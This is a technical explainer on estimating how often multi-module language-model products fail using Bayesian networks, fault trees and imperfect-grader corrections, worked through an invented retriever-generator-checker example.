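# Using Bayesian networks to estimate how often a multi-part AI system fails

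## System failure, module tests and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities linked by conditional probabilities. Reliability engineers use these networks to estimate how often a system fails from what they know about its parts, and researchers have recently started applying them to products built from language models. For example, a product that answers questions from a company's documents may have three modules, or separately testable parts: one that searches the documents, a language model that writes an answer from the results, and a second model that checks the answer before the user sees it. Its developers may have scored hundreds of searches, a few dozen answers and almost no runs of the whole product. A Bayesian network combines these results into one estimate of the probability that the whole product fails, which the developers can update as new results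 come in.

The arithmetic is old and mostly easy. It is harder to judge whether to trust the result when the modules are learned, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written design. Two learned modules can share a weakness that nobody has identified, while the simplest formulas assume that modules have no shared weaknesses.

The method comes from fields where full-system tests are expensive and component tests are plentiful. Wilson, Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment*, drew most of their cases from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They list nuclear weapons and munitions among the systems that statisticians have to assess, often without a single full-system test. Nor can anyone repeat a reactor accident to measure how often it happens. In its guidance NUREG-1855 (2017),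 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes how analysts instead model an accident as a combination of component failures, using failure counts from populations of similar parts. Botts (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics*, adds missiles and medical devices, and notes that many modern systems never fail during testing, which gives classical statistics little information. Analysts in these fields mostly used fault trees, diagrams that combine component failures through AND and OR. Wilson and Huzurbazar (2007), in *Bayesian networks for multilevel system reliability*, used networks for structures too complex for a fault tree.

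Unlike a missile, a language-model product is cheap to run from end to end, but judging its output can still be expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a contract-review benchmark of 510 labelled documents that was estimated to cost around $2 million.

### Demands, failures and the operational profile

A demand is one complete request to the system, such as one user question. To say that the system failed on a demand, an assessor needs a statement of the required service and what reliability engineers call an oracle, a procedure for judging outputs against that statement. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes the failure from the judgement, because a judge can miss a failure or penalise an acceptable answer.

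The failure probability of a module, or of the whole system, is the chance that it fails on a randomly drawn demand. For a system that always responds to the same demand in the same way, Zhao's formula comes down to a weighted sum:

failure probability = Σₓ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. A language model may fail on one run of x and succeed on another, in which case F(x) is the fraction of runs on x that fail. The probabilities P(x) make up the operational profile, the mix of demands the system meets in real use.

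The failure probability depends on the profile as much as on the model. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official hazard statements from web pages about chemical substances. The smallest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed on none of the 20 runs where the substance had one hazard statement and on 30 of the 70 runs where it had two or more. The test covered only nine substances, so the exact rates mean little, but users who look up simple substances would clearly see a different failure probability from users who look up complicated ones, even with the same model. For an assumed profile of 20% simple and 80% complicated substances, the estimated failure probability was between 0.34 and 0.38.

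You can't measure how often a system fails by counting its known faults. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each came up, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing a single fault that comes up every five years.

Failures on a sample of test demands estimate the failure probability only if the testers draw demands independently from the operational profile, the configuration stays fixed and is reset between demands, and the oracle is accurate. For the sampling condition, Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, say that the number of tests for each class of demand should be proportional to how often that class occurs. For independence,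 Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, assume that every task starts in a fresh session, and they warn that agents that carry memory from one task to the next violate the assumption.

### Series and redundant arrangements

The structure function is the rule that says which combinations of module failures make the system fail. In a series arrangement any module failure fails the system. In a redundant arrangement several modules must fail together. Write p₁, p₂, … pₖ for the marginal failure probabilities, that is, each module's own failure probability regardless of what the others do. If the modules fail independently, then

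series: P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

redundant, where all k must fail: P(system fails) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If three modules each fail with probability p = 0.05 per demand, the system's failure probability is 0.143 when they are in series and 0.000125 when they are fully redundant. A majority vote among the three fails when at least two of them do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 0.00725. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that the voting step can fail as well. Because this step is in series with the group of voting models, the system's failure probability can't be lower than the voting step's, however many models take part.

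Both product formulas assume that modules fail independently. If two modules tend to fail on the same demands, the series formula overestimates how often the system fails and the redundant formula underestimates it, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows with measured correlations of 0.58 to 0.92. Assuming independence is therefore conservative for a plain pipeline but dangerous for any system that relies on a backup or a checker.

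### The running example

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. A question-answering product has a retriever, a generator and a checker. The retriever fails if it misses the passage needed to answer the question. The generator fails if it writes a wrong answer from the right passage. A draft is wrong if either module fails, so the two are in series. The system fails only if the draft is wrong and the checker passes it, so the checker is redundant with the other two modules. The structure function for system failure is therefore (retriever fails or generator fails) and checker fails.

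The rule above ignores two cases. A generator can sometimes answer correctly without the passage, and the checker can reject a correct draft. The second is a nuisance to the user but doesn't count as a system failure here.

The team tested the modules separately. The retriever missed the needed passage on 20 of 400 questions. The generator, given the right passage every time, answered 3 of 60 questions wrongly. The checker passed 4 of 40 drafts in which the testers had planted an error.

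### From test counts to failure probabilities

The generator failed 3 of 60 tests, a rate of 0.05, but many values of its true failure probability p could have produced that count. Bayesian updating estimates how probable each value is. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over p held before seeing the tests. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each value of p by the chance of the observed result under that value, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. This gives the posterior, the updated distribution over p.

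For counts of failures the calculation has a closed form. The chance of f failures in n independent tests is proportional to pᶠ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶠ. The Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying the two only adds the exponents, so a Beta prior turns into another Beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) with f failures in n tests becomes Beta(a + f, b + n − f)

The uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 alike, is Beta(1, 1). After f failures in n demands, the posterior is Beta(1 + f, 1 + n − f), whose mean is (1 + f)/(2 + n). This mean is also the probability the assessor should give to a failure on the next demand.

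| Module | Failures / tests | Posterior | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 20 / 400 | Beta(21, 381) | 0.052 | 0.033 to 0.076 |
| Generator | 3 / 60 | Beta(4, 58) | 0.065 | 0.018 to 0.137 |
| Checker | 4 / 40 | Beta(5, 37) | 0.119 | 0.041 to 0.231 |

The more familiar error bars, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), do badly at these sample sizes. The generator's interval runs from −0.005 to 0.105, and a module with no observed failures gets an interval of zero width. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Beta posterior or the Wilson score interval, an older formula designed for proportions.

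The system estimate uses the mean failure probabilities of the three modules. A draft is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − 0.052)(1 − 0.065) = 0.113. Assuming independence, the system fails with probability 0.113 × 0.119 = 0.0135, or about once in 74 questions. The means can be used directly because each failure probability enters the formula only once and the assessor learned about each from separate tests. The posterior for the system's failure probability has a standard deviation of about 0.007, half the estimate. Uncertainty about the checker, which was tested 40 times, contributes more to that spread than uncertainty about the other two modules combined. End-to-end testing alone would have been a slow way to reach this estimate, because at a failure probability of 0.0135, a hundred complete runs have about a one in four chance of showing no failures.

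The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because it counts as two extra tests, one of them a failure. This hardly changes the retriever's estimated failure probability but raises the checker's from 0.100 to 0.119. The raw frequencies would give a system failure probability of 0.0098, and the priors raise that by more than a third. Before any testing, three uniform priors imply that the system fails on 3 demands in 8 on average, although nobody chose that assumption. Wilson and colleagues describe the same effect in series systems, where uniform priors on k components imply a mean system reliability of 2⁻ᵏ. There is no settled alternative in practice. The reliability studies that Botts cites started from prior mean success probabilities of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.98.

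### The same calculation as a network

A Bayesian network holds this calculation in a form that survives complications. Three nodes cover the drafting half of the example: R (the retriever fails), G (the generator fails) and D (the draft is wrong). One arrow runs from R to D and another from G to D, which makes R and G the parents of D. The arrows may not form a loop. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of states, is then the product of each node's probability given its parents:

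P(R, G, D) = P(R) × P(G) × P(D | R, G)

R and G have no parents, so their factors are the test-based estimates, 0.052 and 0.065. The last factor is a conditional probability table with one row for each combination of the parents' states. The table below also shows how often each combination occurs, in the right-hand column.

| Retriever | Generator | P(draft wrong) | Probability of this combination |
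|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | 0 | 0.887 |
| works | fails | 1 | 0.061 |
| fails | works | 1 | 0.049 |
| fails | fails | 1 | 0.003 |

The last three rows add up to the 0.113 found above. Since every entry in the third column is 0 or 1, the table works like an OR gate in a fault tree. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of table for a pipeline of planner, evaluator and generator, but with confidence scores for single answers as inputs instead of test counts.

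A network is worth using when the entries lie between 0 and 1. Wilson and colleagues describe a system that works with probability 0.9 when all three of its components work, and still works with probability 0.4 when only the first has failed. Suppose the generator in the running example answered correctly from memory on a tenth of the questions where the retriever misses. The assessor would change the last two entries to 0.9, and the probability of a wrong draft would fall to 0.108.

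The assessor can also work backwards from a wrong draft to its likely cause. Given a wrong draft, the probability that the retriever failed rises from 0.052 to 0.052/0.113, or 0.46. If someone then gives the generator the right passage for that question and it still answers wrongly, the probability that the retriever failed drops back to 0.052, because the generator's failure already explains the wrong draft. Both results follow from the joint distribution.

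To complete the system, the assessor adds a node C for the checker missing an error and a node S for system failure, with arrows into S from D and C. No arrow or common parent connects C with R, G or D. The assessor is therefore making the substantial assumption that the checker misses errors at the same rate however hard the question was and whatever made the draft wrong.

### Failing together and linked beliefs

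"Dependent" can mean two different things when applied to a pair of modules, and the meaning affects the failure estimate. Suppose the team adds a second checker of the same make, so that a wrong draft reaches the user only if both checkers miss the error. Each has a mean miss probability of 0.119, so the product formula gives a probability of 0.0142 that both miss.

Co-failure means that modules fail on the same demand. A shared cause, such as a common base model or an unusually hard question, can make both checkers miss the same errors. In the extreme case they miss exactly the same errors, so the second checker adds nothing and the probability of a double miss is 0.119, more than eight times the product of the two miss rates. This would be true even if the assessor knew both miss rates exactly.

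An assessor's beliefs about two components can be linked even when the components fail independently. Suppose the two checkers miss errors independently, but the team has tested only one and applies the result to both. If the true miss probability p is higher than the mean estimate of 0.119, it is higher for both checkers. The assessor must therefore average p² over the posterior Beta(5, 37), which gives 0.0166, compared with 0.0142 from multiplying the means. Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. According to the NRC guidance, it matters when the same data supply the probabilities of two or more events. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, explains that an analyst who ignores it will underestimate the mean risk.

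The effect has usually been very small in nuclear studies. Choi attributes this to the large number of diverse contributors to reactor risk and to the use of data from the individual plant. A product with three or four modules has few contributors, so an assessor shouldn't assume the effect is small there without checking.

In a network, a shared cause of co-failure is a common parent of the failure events, such as a "hard question" node with arrows to both checkers. Linked beliefs need a common parent one level up, among the unknown failure probabilities. More testing reduces the effect of linked beliefs. With 4,000 planted errors instead of 40 and a similar miss rate, the gap of 0.0024 between the averaged square and the product would shrink to about 0.00002. Co-failure would be as large as before, and the team would learn nothing about it from testing the checkers one at a time on different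 drafts.

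## Drawing the network from the system's design

The running example needs only five nodes because the product has three modules and one way of failing. Real products have more modules and more ways of failing, and the assessor has to work out the nodes and arrows from the design. Wilson and colleagues called this step an open research area in 2006, when statisticians already had fairly well-studied methods for choosing priors. A mistake here can do more damage than a poor prior, because more tests will eventually outweigh the prior, but no amount of testing the listed modules will make up for one the assessor left out.

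### From modules to nodes

The assessor starts by listing the modules and the ways each can fail. In *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues use three classes of failure that suit almost any technology. An omission is a missing output, a commission is an output that appears when it shouldn't, and a malfunction is an output that appears but is wrong. In the running example, it is an omission if the retriever returns nothing and a malfunction if it returns an outdated passage.

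Records of real incidents help a team find failures that none of its members would think of. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, sorted 150 production incidents into 23 failure modes under five headings: retrieval, generation, tools, orchestration and integration. Orchestration is the code that decides which module runs next, and it belongs on the list of modules because it can fail too. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a tool that searches this code for bugs before anyone runs it. On a test suite, it found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were correct. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies each failure by the stage where it occurred and by whether the agent, the surrounding system or their interaction caused it, which helps an assessor assign the failure to a node.

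Each failure mode becomes a node, defined as an event that a test can score as true or false on a single demand. The retriever's node, for example, could be "none of the retrieved passages contains the answer" but not "the retriever is unreliable". The checker can miss an error only when the draft contains one, and most drafts don't, so its node should be "the checker would pass a wrong draft for this question". Testers can score that on any question by planting an error in the draft.

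The tests also determine how finely to divide the system. Srinivas (2013), in *A probabilistic approach to hierarchical model-based diagnosis*, shows how to treat a component with four two-state parts as one node that is either ok or broken. If any broken part breaks the component, 15 of the 16 combinations of part states count as broken. A retriever might consist of a query rewriter, an embedding model, an index and a reranker, but if the team only tests it as a whole, one node is enough.

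The arrows follow the data, from each output to whatever reads it.

### Turning gates into tables

Engineers often have the structure function already, in the form of a fault tree. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, give a recipe for converting any fault tree into a network. Each basic failure becomes a node without parents, and each gate becomes a node whose parents are the gate's inputs. The gate determines the table:

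| Gate | Probability that the gate's output fails |
|---|---|
| AND | 1 if all parents have failed, otherwise 0 |
| OR | 1 if at least one parent has failed, otherwise 0 |
| k out of n | 1 if at least k of the n parents have failed, otherwise 0 |

The same failure can appear in several branches of a fault tree, but it must appear only once in the network. Suppose two checkers compare the draft with the retrieved passage, so that a retriever failure misleads both. If the assessor gives each checker its own retriever node, the calculated probability of misleading both is 0.052 × 0.052, or 0.0027, instead of the 0.052 obtained with one shared node.

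A node with n two-state parents needs a probability table with 2ⁿ rows, one for each combination of the parents' states. Three parents give 8 rows and ten give 1,024. If the entries are all 0 or 1, a program can fill them in from the name of the gate. Entries that have to be measured are harder to get, because some combinations rarely occur. In the running example, the retriever and generator fail together on about one question in 300, so collecting 20 examples of that row would take about 6,000 questions.

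Entries of 0 and 1 are right only if the design guarantees the outcome. Tunctürk and colleagues note that an early error doesn't always reach the output unchanged, because a later agent can mask it or convert it into another kind of error. A generator that answers from memory when the retriever misses masks the error, so its table needs a probability between 0 and 1. A generator that declines to answer when it finds no relevant passage changes a malfunction into an omission, which the team may not count as a failure. To represent this, the assessor can give the retriever node separate states for the right passage, no passage and a misleading passage.

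Ignoring masking makes the estimate too pessimistic. Donaldson and colleagues used a strict OR gate, and their network substantially overestimated the chance of failure on StrategyQA, a question-answering benchmark. They suggest that the gate passed upstream warnings to the result even when the final answer was correct. Warnings from two of the three stages were also close to random on that benchmark, so a better gate alone might not have fixed the estimate.

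A shortcut called the noisy-OR gate avoids filling in 2ⁿ measured entries. It needs one number cᵢ for each parent, the probability that this parent's failure alone brings the system down, and one leak probability l, the chance of failure when no listed parent has failed:

P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − l) × ∏(1 − cᵢ), taking the product over the parents that have failed

Portinale and Bobbio apply this formula to an industrial controller with a shared spare power supply that is available 30% of the time. A power failure then stops the controller with probability 0.7, or 0.70003 with a leak of 0.0001. The formula assumes that each failed parent has an independent chance of causing a failure. This assumption can be wrong for language models. For example, a generator may still work when a passage is missing or when the prompt is too long, but fail when both happen together.

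### Nodes that designers leave out

Designers tend to draw the network from the architecture diagram alone. The rule that merges several outputs is easy to miss because it may be only a few lines of code. In Portinale and Bobbio's controller, three channels process the same signal and a voter takes the majority. The fault tree has 59 minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that stop the system. The voter failing alone is one of them, and the other 58 each require two failures.

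The fallback for an unavailable module also needs a node, because it can change the structure function. In the three-model vote from earlier, each model fails with probability 0.05 and the vote fails with probability 0.00725. If one model times out and the remaining two must agree, the vote fails when either of them fails, and its failure probability rises to 0.0975, about 13 times as high. The assessor can add a node for "all three models responded" and make it a parent of the vote. Tunctürk and colleagues left their two-model fallback out of the network, and that fallback caused the vote's only failure in their tests.

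An interface between two modules can fail while both modules work. Paul and Nandy describe a retrieval pipeline whose F1 score, a measure of answer quality that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.82 to 0.59 after someone rebuilt the search index. The rebuild changed the scaling of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the retriever uses to compare texts. The retriever then sent the generator many irrelevant documents, and the generator wrote confident but wrong answers. Nobody noticed for 11 days, and every module's health check passed throughout.

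The health checks in such systems mostly track response times and error rates, so the incident doesn't prove that the retriever would also have passed an accuracy test. But the tests in the running example could well have missed the problem. The retriever passes if its results include the needed passage, and the testers gave the generator the right passage every time, so neither test covers the case where the right passage is buried among irrelevant ones. An interface node, "the retrieved text reaches the generator in a form it can use", adds this condition to the network, but its probability has to come from testing the two modules together.

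The 11 days also show that interface failures may not be spread randomly across demands. If a pipeline has one such episode a year, the fault is present on 3% of days, and on those days it affects a large share of questions. A yearly average failure rate would be too high for an ordinary day and far too low for a day with the fault. Paul and Nandy's conclusion that compound systems fail at the boundaries between components and "not within them" is too strong, since two of their own five categories are retrieval failures and generation failures. Their incident reports also can't be used to estimate failure probabilities, because nobody counted the demands that went well.

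A node for input difficulty should be defined by something the assessor can observe before seeing the answer, such as whether the question needs two passages. Defining hard questions as the ones the generator gets wrong would be circular. Tunctürk and colleagues had a version of this problem because they grouped substances by the number of hazard statements in the official record, which a deployed system doesn't know in advance. They note that sorting real usage would require a substitute such as molecular size.

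Shared causes are harder to define. Tunctürk and colleagues list prompt templates, evidence sources and overlapping training data as things that agents typically share even when their base models differ. For a shared base model, the node should be something like "this question falls where the base model is weak", because that varies between questions. A node called "common base model" would have no effect, since the model is the same on every demand and the node would always be in the same state. No test can directly score whether a question falls in a weak area unless someone has mapped the model's weaknesses. A leak probability can stand in for causes that nobody has identified, but its value is a guess, and for a system as reliable as the running example, that guess could easily dominate the result.

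### Retries and feedback loops

Many products retry failed steps, which creates a loop that a Bayesian network can't contain. If the checker rejects a draft, for example, the generator may write another one, so the generator's output affects the checker and the checker's verdict affects the generator.

The simplest way to handle retries is to score only the final accepted output. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) does this for a group of agents that build insurance risk models, and Donaldson and colleagues do it for their pipeline. The graph stays small, but it no longer shows how many attempts an answer took or which attempt went wrong. The assessor must also take the failure counts from runs that included retries. Accepted drafts have already been through the checker, so tests of first drafts don't measure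 how often accepted drafts fail.

The alternative is to unroll the loop in time, with separate nodes for the first draft, the first check, the second draft and so on. Montani, Portinale and colleagues (2005) automated a conversion of this type for fault trees that involve time, in *DBNet, a tool to convert Dynamic Fault Trees into Dynamic Bayesian Networks*. Unrolling needs a limit on the number of attempts. Some designs already have one, such as the recovery protocol in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), which makes failure handling a bounded process instead of leaving it to the model. Unrolling also needs a table of how likely a second attempt is to succeed after the first fails, and few teams have tested that.

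The missing table matters even with a single retry. Suppose the product in the running example allows one retry, the checker never rejects a correct draft, and its misses on the two attempts are independent. With the earlier mean failure probabilities, the system fails on 0.0148 of questions if the retry runs a new search and writes a new draft, both independent of the first attempt. If the generator reuses the same passages, a retriever failure spoils both drafts and the figure is 0.0194. Both are higher than the 0.0135 without retries because, after the checker catches a wrong draft, the retry can produce another that it misses. The retry also gives the user more answers. An assessor who collapsed the loop but kept the first-draft numbers would still report 0.0135.

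### Generating the failure logic automatically

Writing the structure function by hand is slow and has to be repeated whenever the design changes. HiP-HOPS, short for Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies, automates part of the work. An engineer annotates each module with local expressions that relate failures at its output to failures at its inputs and faults inside it. The program then starts from a failure at the system's output and works backwards along the connections, joining the local expressions into fault trees. For the running example, two annotations would be enough:

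wrong draft = passage missing at input OR generator fault

wrong answer delivered = wrong draft at input AND checker fault

They give the same structure function as before when combined with a retriever fault as the cause of the missing passage. When the program finds a loop, it includes the loop's failure logic once and warns the analyst to check it.

Automation helps most when there are many designs to compare. In an example from Papadopoulos and colleagues, a ship's fuel system had 19,683 possible arrangements, and a designer had examined 12 by hand. The tool found arrangements that beat most of those 12 on cost and availability. For language-model products, Tunctürk and colleagues wrote their expressions by hand. They also point to a version called HiP-HOPS-LLM, which can derive the failure logic from a workflow built in LangGraph, a popular framework for agents.

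The program can only combine what engineers have annotated. Tracing the data flow won't reveal that components share a base model, because the shared model isn't a data connection. HiP-HOPS lets an engineer attach a failure to a whole subsystem, such as electromagnetic interference that disables all its outputs. An engineer could add a weakness of the base model in the same way, but only after someone suspects it.

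### Networks over assurance claims

Some similar-looking Bayesian networks in the safety literature produce a confidence score for a safety case, rather than an estimate of how often the system fails. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and the networks' nodes are claims in that argument. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built one for the object detector of a self-parking car. Its nodes cover the completeness of the training data, the uncertainty of the model and the adequacy of the tests, among other things. They derived the graph from a fault tree with AND and OR gates, but experts set most of the initial probability tables.

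A score of 0.9 from such a network measures confidence in a claim, so it doesn't mean that the detector fails on one demand in ten. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats confidence in a top-level claim as a function of confidence in everything that supports it, and the claim may not be about how often failures occur. Even if it is about failures, confidence in it must be converted into a failure probability. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no faults at all. If a faulty system would fail on 5% of demands, the overall failure probability is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. If it would fail on half of them, the overall probability is 0.05. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a careful version of this conversion, which uses confidence in the absence of faults to estimate long-run survival without critical failures. That method is of little use in the running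 example, because tests have already found faults in all three modules.

The arithmetic in these networks is also contested. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) used a Bayesian network to carry confidence from evidence to claims, but *Safe AI* (2022) warns that such methods can give implausible results. An assessor can still use a claims network to decide how far to trust the test data, but shouldn't enter its output into a failure network as a failure probability.

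### The running example with and without a shared cause

Without a shared cause, the running example has these five nodes:

| Node | Event | Parents | Probability that the event is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | The retriever misses the needed passage | none | 0.052 |
| G | The generator would answer wrongly from the right passage | none | 0.065 |
| D | The draft is wrong | R, G | 1 if R or G is true, otherwise 0 |
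| C | The checker would pass a wrong draft | none | 0.119 |
| S | The user receives a wrong answer | D, C | 1 if D and C are both true, otherwise 0 |

Now suppose the generator and the checker run on the same base model. The assessor adds a node W, "the base model is weak on this question", with arrows to G and C. G and C then each need a two-row table instead of a single number. For illustration, let W be true for 5% of questions, and let the generator and the checker each fail on half of those. Their overall failure rates must still match the module tests, so their failure probabilities on all other questions must be lower, at 0.042 for the generator and 0.099 for the checker.

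| | Without W | With W |
|---|---|---|
| Generator fails | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Draft is wrong | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Checker misses a planted error | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Checker misses an error in a draft that is actually wrong | 0.119 | 0.192 |
| System fails | 0.0135 | 0.0218 |

The system now fails about once in 46 questions instead of once in 74. The checker is no worse on average, but a disproportionate share of the wrong drafts come from questions where it is also weak. Planted errors don't reveal this, because the testers spread them evenly over all questions. The team's test counts fit both networks equally well.

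## Turning unlike test results into evidence

A test result enters a network through its likelihood, the probability of getting that result for each possible value of the failure probability p. The likelihood used for the generator's 3 failures in 60 tests, p³(1 − p)⁵⁷, is right only if the team drew the questions independently from real use and judged every answer correctly. Most of the results available to a team don't meet both conditions, so their likelihoods depend on something besides p.

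| Kind of result | What it depends on besides the failure probability |
|---|---|
| Benchmark count | how the benchmark's questions differ from those in real use |
| Planted-error test | whether planted errors are as easy to miss as real ones |
| Score from an automatic grader | how often the grader passes failures and fails good outputs |
| Field log | what share of failures users notice and report |
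| Drift alarm | how often the alarm sounds with and without a failure |
| Model's own confidence | how often answers with that score turn out to be wrong |

For example, the checker's 4 misses in 40 tests are evidence of how often it misses planted errors, which may be easier to catch than the product's own errors. The assessor should either give the miss rates for planted and real errors separate nodes and state how they are related, or test the checker on wrong drafts that the product has written.

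### Imperfect graders

Many teams have a language model grade outputs because human grading is slow. Suppose the grader passes 20% of the failures and fails 2% of the good outputs. The probability that it reports a failure is then

g = 0.80p + 0.02(1 − p)

If the true failure rate p is 0.05, the reported rate g is 0.04 + 0.019, or 0.059. This is close to the true rate only because the grader's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, and about a third of the reported failures are good outputs. If the true rate were 0.01, the same grader would report 0.028.

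The likelihood of f reported failures in n outputs is proportional to gᶠ(1 − g)ⁿ⁻ᶠ. If this grader had reported the generator's 3 failures in 60 outputs, the posterior mean would be 0.059 instead of 0.065, and the 95% interval would widen from 0.018–0.137 to 0.005–0.151. In the network, the grader's verdict is a child of the failure node, with a two-row probability table.

An assessor who wants a single corrected rate can solve the equation for p. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the solution, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

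p = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of failures the grader catches, here 0.80, and specificity is the share of good outputs it passes, here 0.98. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula needs a grader that does better than random guessing. The formula becomes unstable when the grader is only slightly better. With a denominator of 0.78, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes 1.3 points in the corrected rate. If the sensitivity were 0.20, the same error would become 5.6 points.

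*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen estimator with one that starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled sample. The second estimator adjusts that rate based on how much the failure rate reported by the grader differs between the labelled sample and the full test set. This avoids dividing by a small number, but people have to label outputs from the system under test. With Rogan–Gladen, a team can reuse the grader's measured error rates for a new model if the grader makes mistakes on the new model's outputs at the same rates as before.

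That is a strong condition, because a grader's error rate can vary with the data. The grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had an error rate of 2.3% on one product catalogue and 21.8% on another. Small labelled samples are also a problem. On the first catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

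The assessor therefore has to include the uncertainty about the grader's error rates in the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a grader that judged whether remarks by different reviewers were similar. On labelled examples, the grader recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers drew both recognition rates at random 10,000 times from distributions based on these counts, and resampled the 82 papers under review each time. They used the spread of the corrected rates to get an interval. A Bayesian network can represent the same uncertainty with a Beta distribution for each error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also proposes choosing the labelled sample adaptively to shorten the interval.

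Some graders miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a commercial grader that caught about a fifth of the defects in conversations with transaction agents. If such a grader reported a 10% failure rate, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the grader's specificity. This range is rough because the paper measured how many patterns of defect the grader caught, while the formula needs its sensitivity on single turns. The paper also argues that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. If labels had established a sensitivity of 0.20, zero reported failures in 1,000 outputs would put the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 0.015, compared with 0.003 for a perfect grader.

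A log of user complaints can be treated as a grader with unknown and probably low sensitivity. Thirteen complaints in 10,000 questions would fit a failure probability of 0.013 if users report a tenth of the wrong answers, and 0.0026 if they report half. A longer log wouldn't show which reporting rate is right, but checking a random sample of the logged answers by hand would. Logs do have the advantage that their questions come from real use.

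### Repeated runs on the same inputs

Testers often run each input several times because a language model's output varies. An input that causes a failure on the first run will often cause one on the tenth as well, so ten runs on one input are worth much less than single runs on ten inputs. A standard correction is

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per input, and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same input. Seventy runs, with 10 per input and a correlation of 0.9, count as 70/9.1, or about 8 tests.

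In the hazard-statement tests by Tunctürk and colleagues, the 70 runs on substances with two or more statements covered seven substances, and all 30 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's failures came from three of them. If the assessor treats the runs as independent, the posterior for the failure probability has a standard deviation of 0.058. Dividing both the failures and the successes by 9.1 raises the standard deviation to 0.15.

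Clustering can also make two models look more different than they are. In the same tests, all of Gemini-2.5-Flash's failures came from one substance. If the two models failed independently on each run, they should have failed together on about three of the 70 runs, but they never did. This is only weak evidence that the models differ, because when failures are counted by substance, the probability of no overlap by chance is 4/7.

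Repeated runs show how often a particular input causes a failure. To estimate the failure probability over all demands, the team should test new inputs. If the generator's 60 tests had been five runs on each of 12 questions, with a correlation of 0.9 between runs on the same question, they would count as 13 independent tests. The estimated failure probability would rise from 0.065 to 0.110, only because the uniform prior would carry more weight.

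### Tests that may depend on each other

Tests can also depend on the ones before them, for instance when an agent's memory stays corrupted after its first mistake. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two unknowns. One is the failure probability x, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The likelihood of n tests without a failure is

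L(x, λ) = (1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger than x, failures tend to cluster, and so do successes. If λ equals 1, the first result determines all the others. A system with a failure probability of 0.001 would then pass 10,000 tests in a row with probability 0.999, compared with 0.00005 if the tests were independent.

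An assessor who doesn't know λ can state how probable they consider positive and negative dependence, along with their prior for x. The method then searches all the joint priors that fit these statements for the one that gives the least confidence that x is below a required bound. Salako and Zhao used a bound of 0.0001, a target from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, and gave each kind of dependence a 5% probability. As failure-free tests accumulated, confidence in the bound rose to a peak, then fell towards zero. Negative dependence made no visible difference. Any nonzero probability of positive dependence eventually led to the fall, because a long run of successes is as likely as a single success when λ = 1.

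This result depends on the worst-case prior, which puts the doubt about positive dependence on systems that do not meet the bound and get the same result on every test. Most assessors would spread their doubt more widely. But Salako and Zhao give realistic reasons why an unreliable system might keep passing, such as tests that are too easy or an oracle that misses failures.
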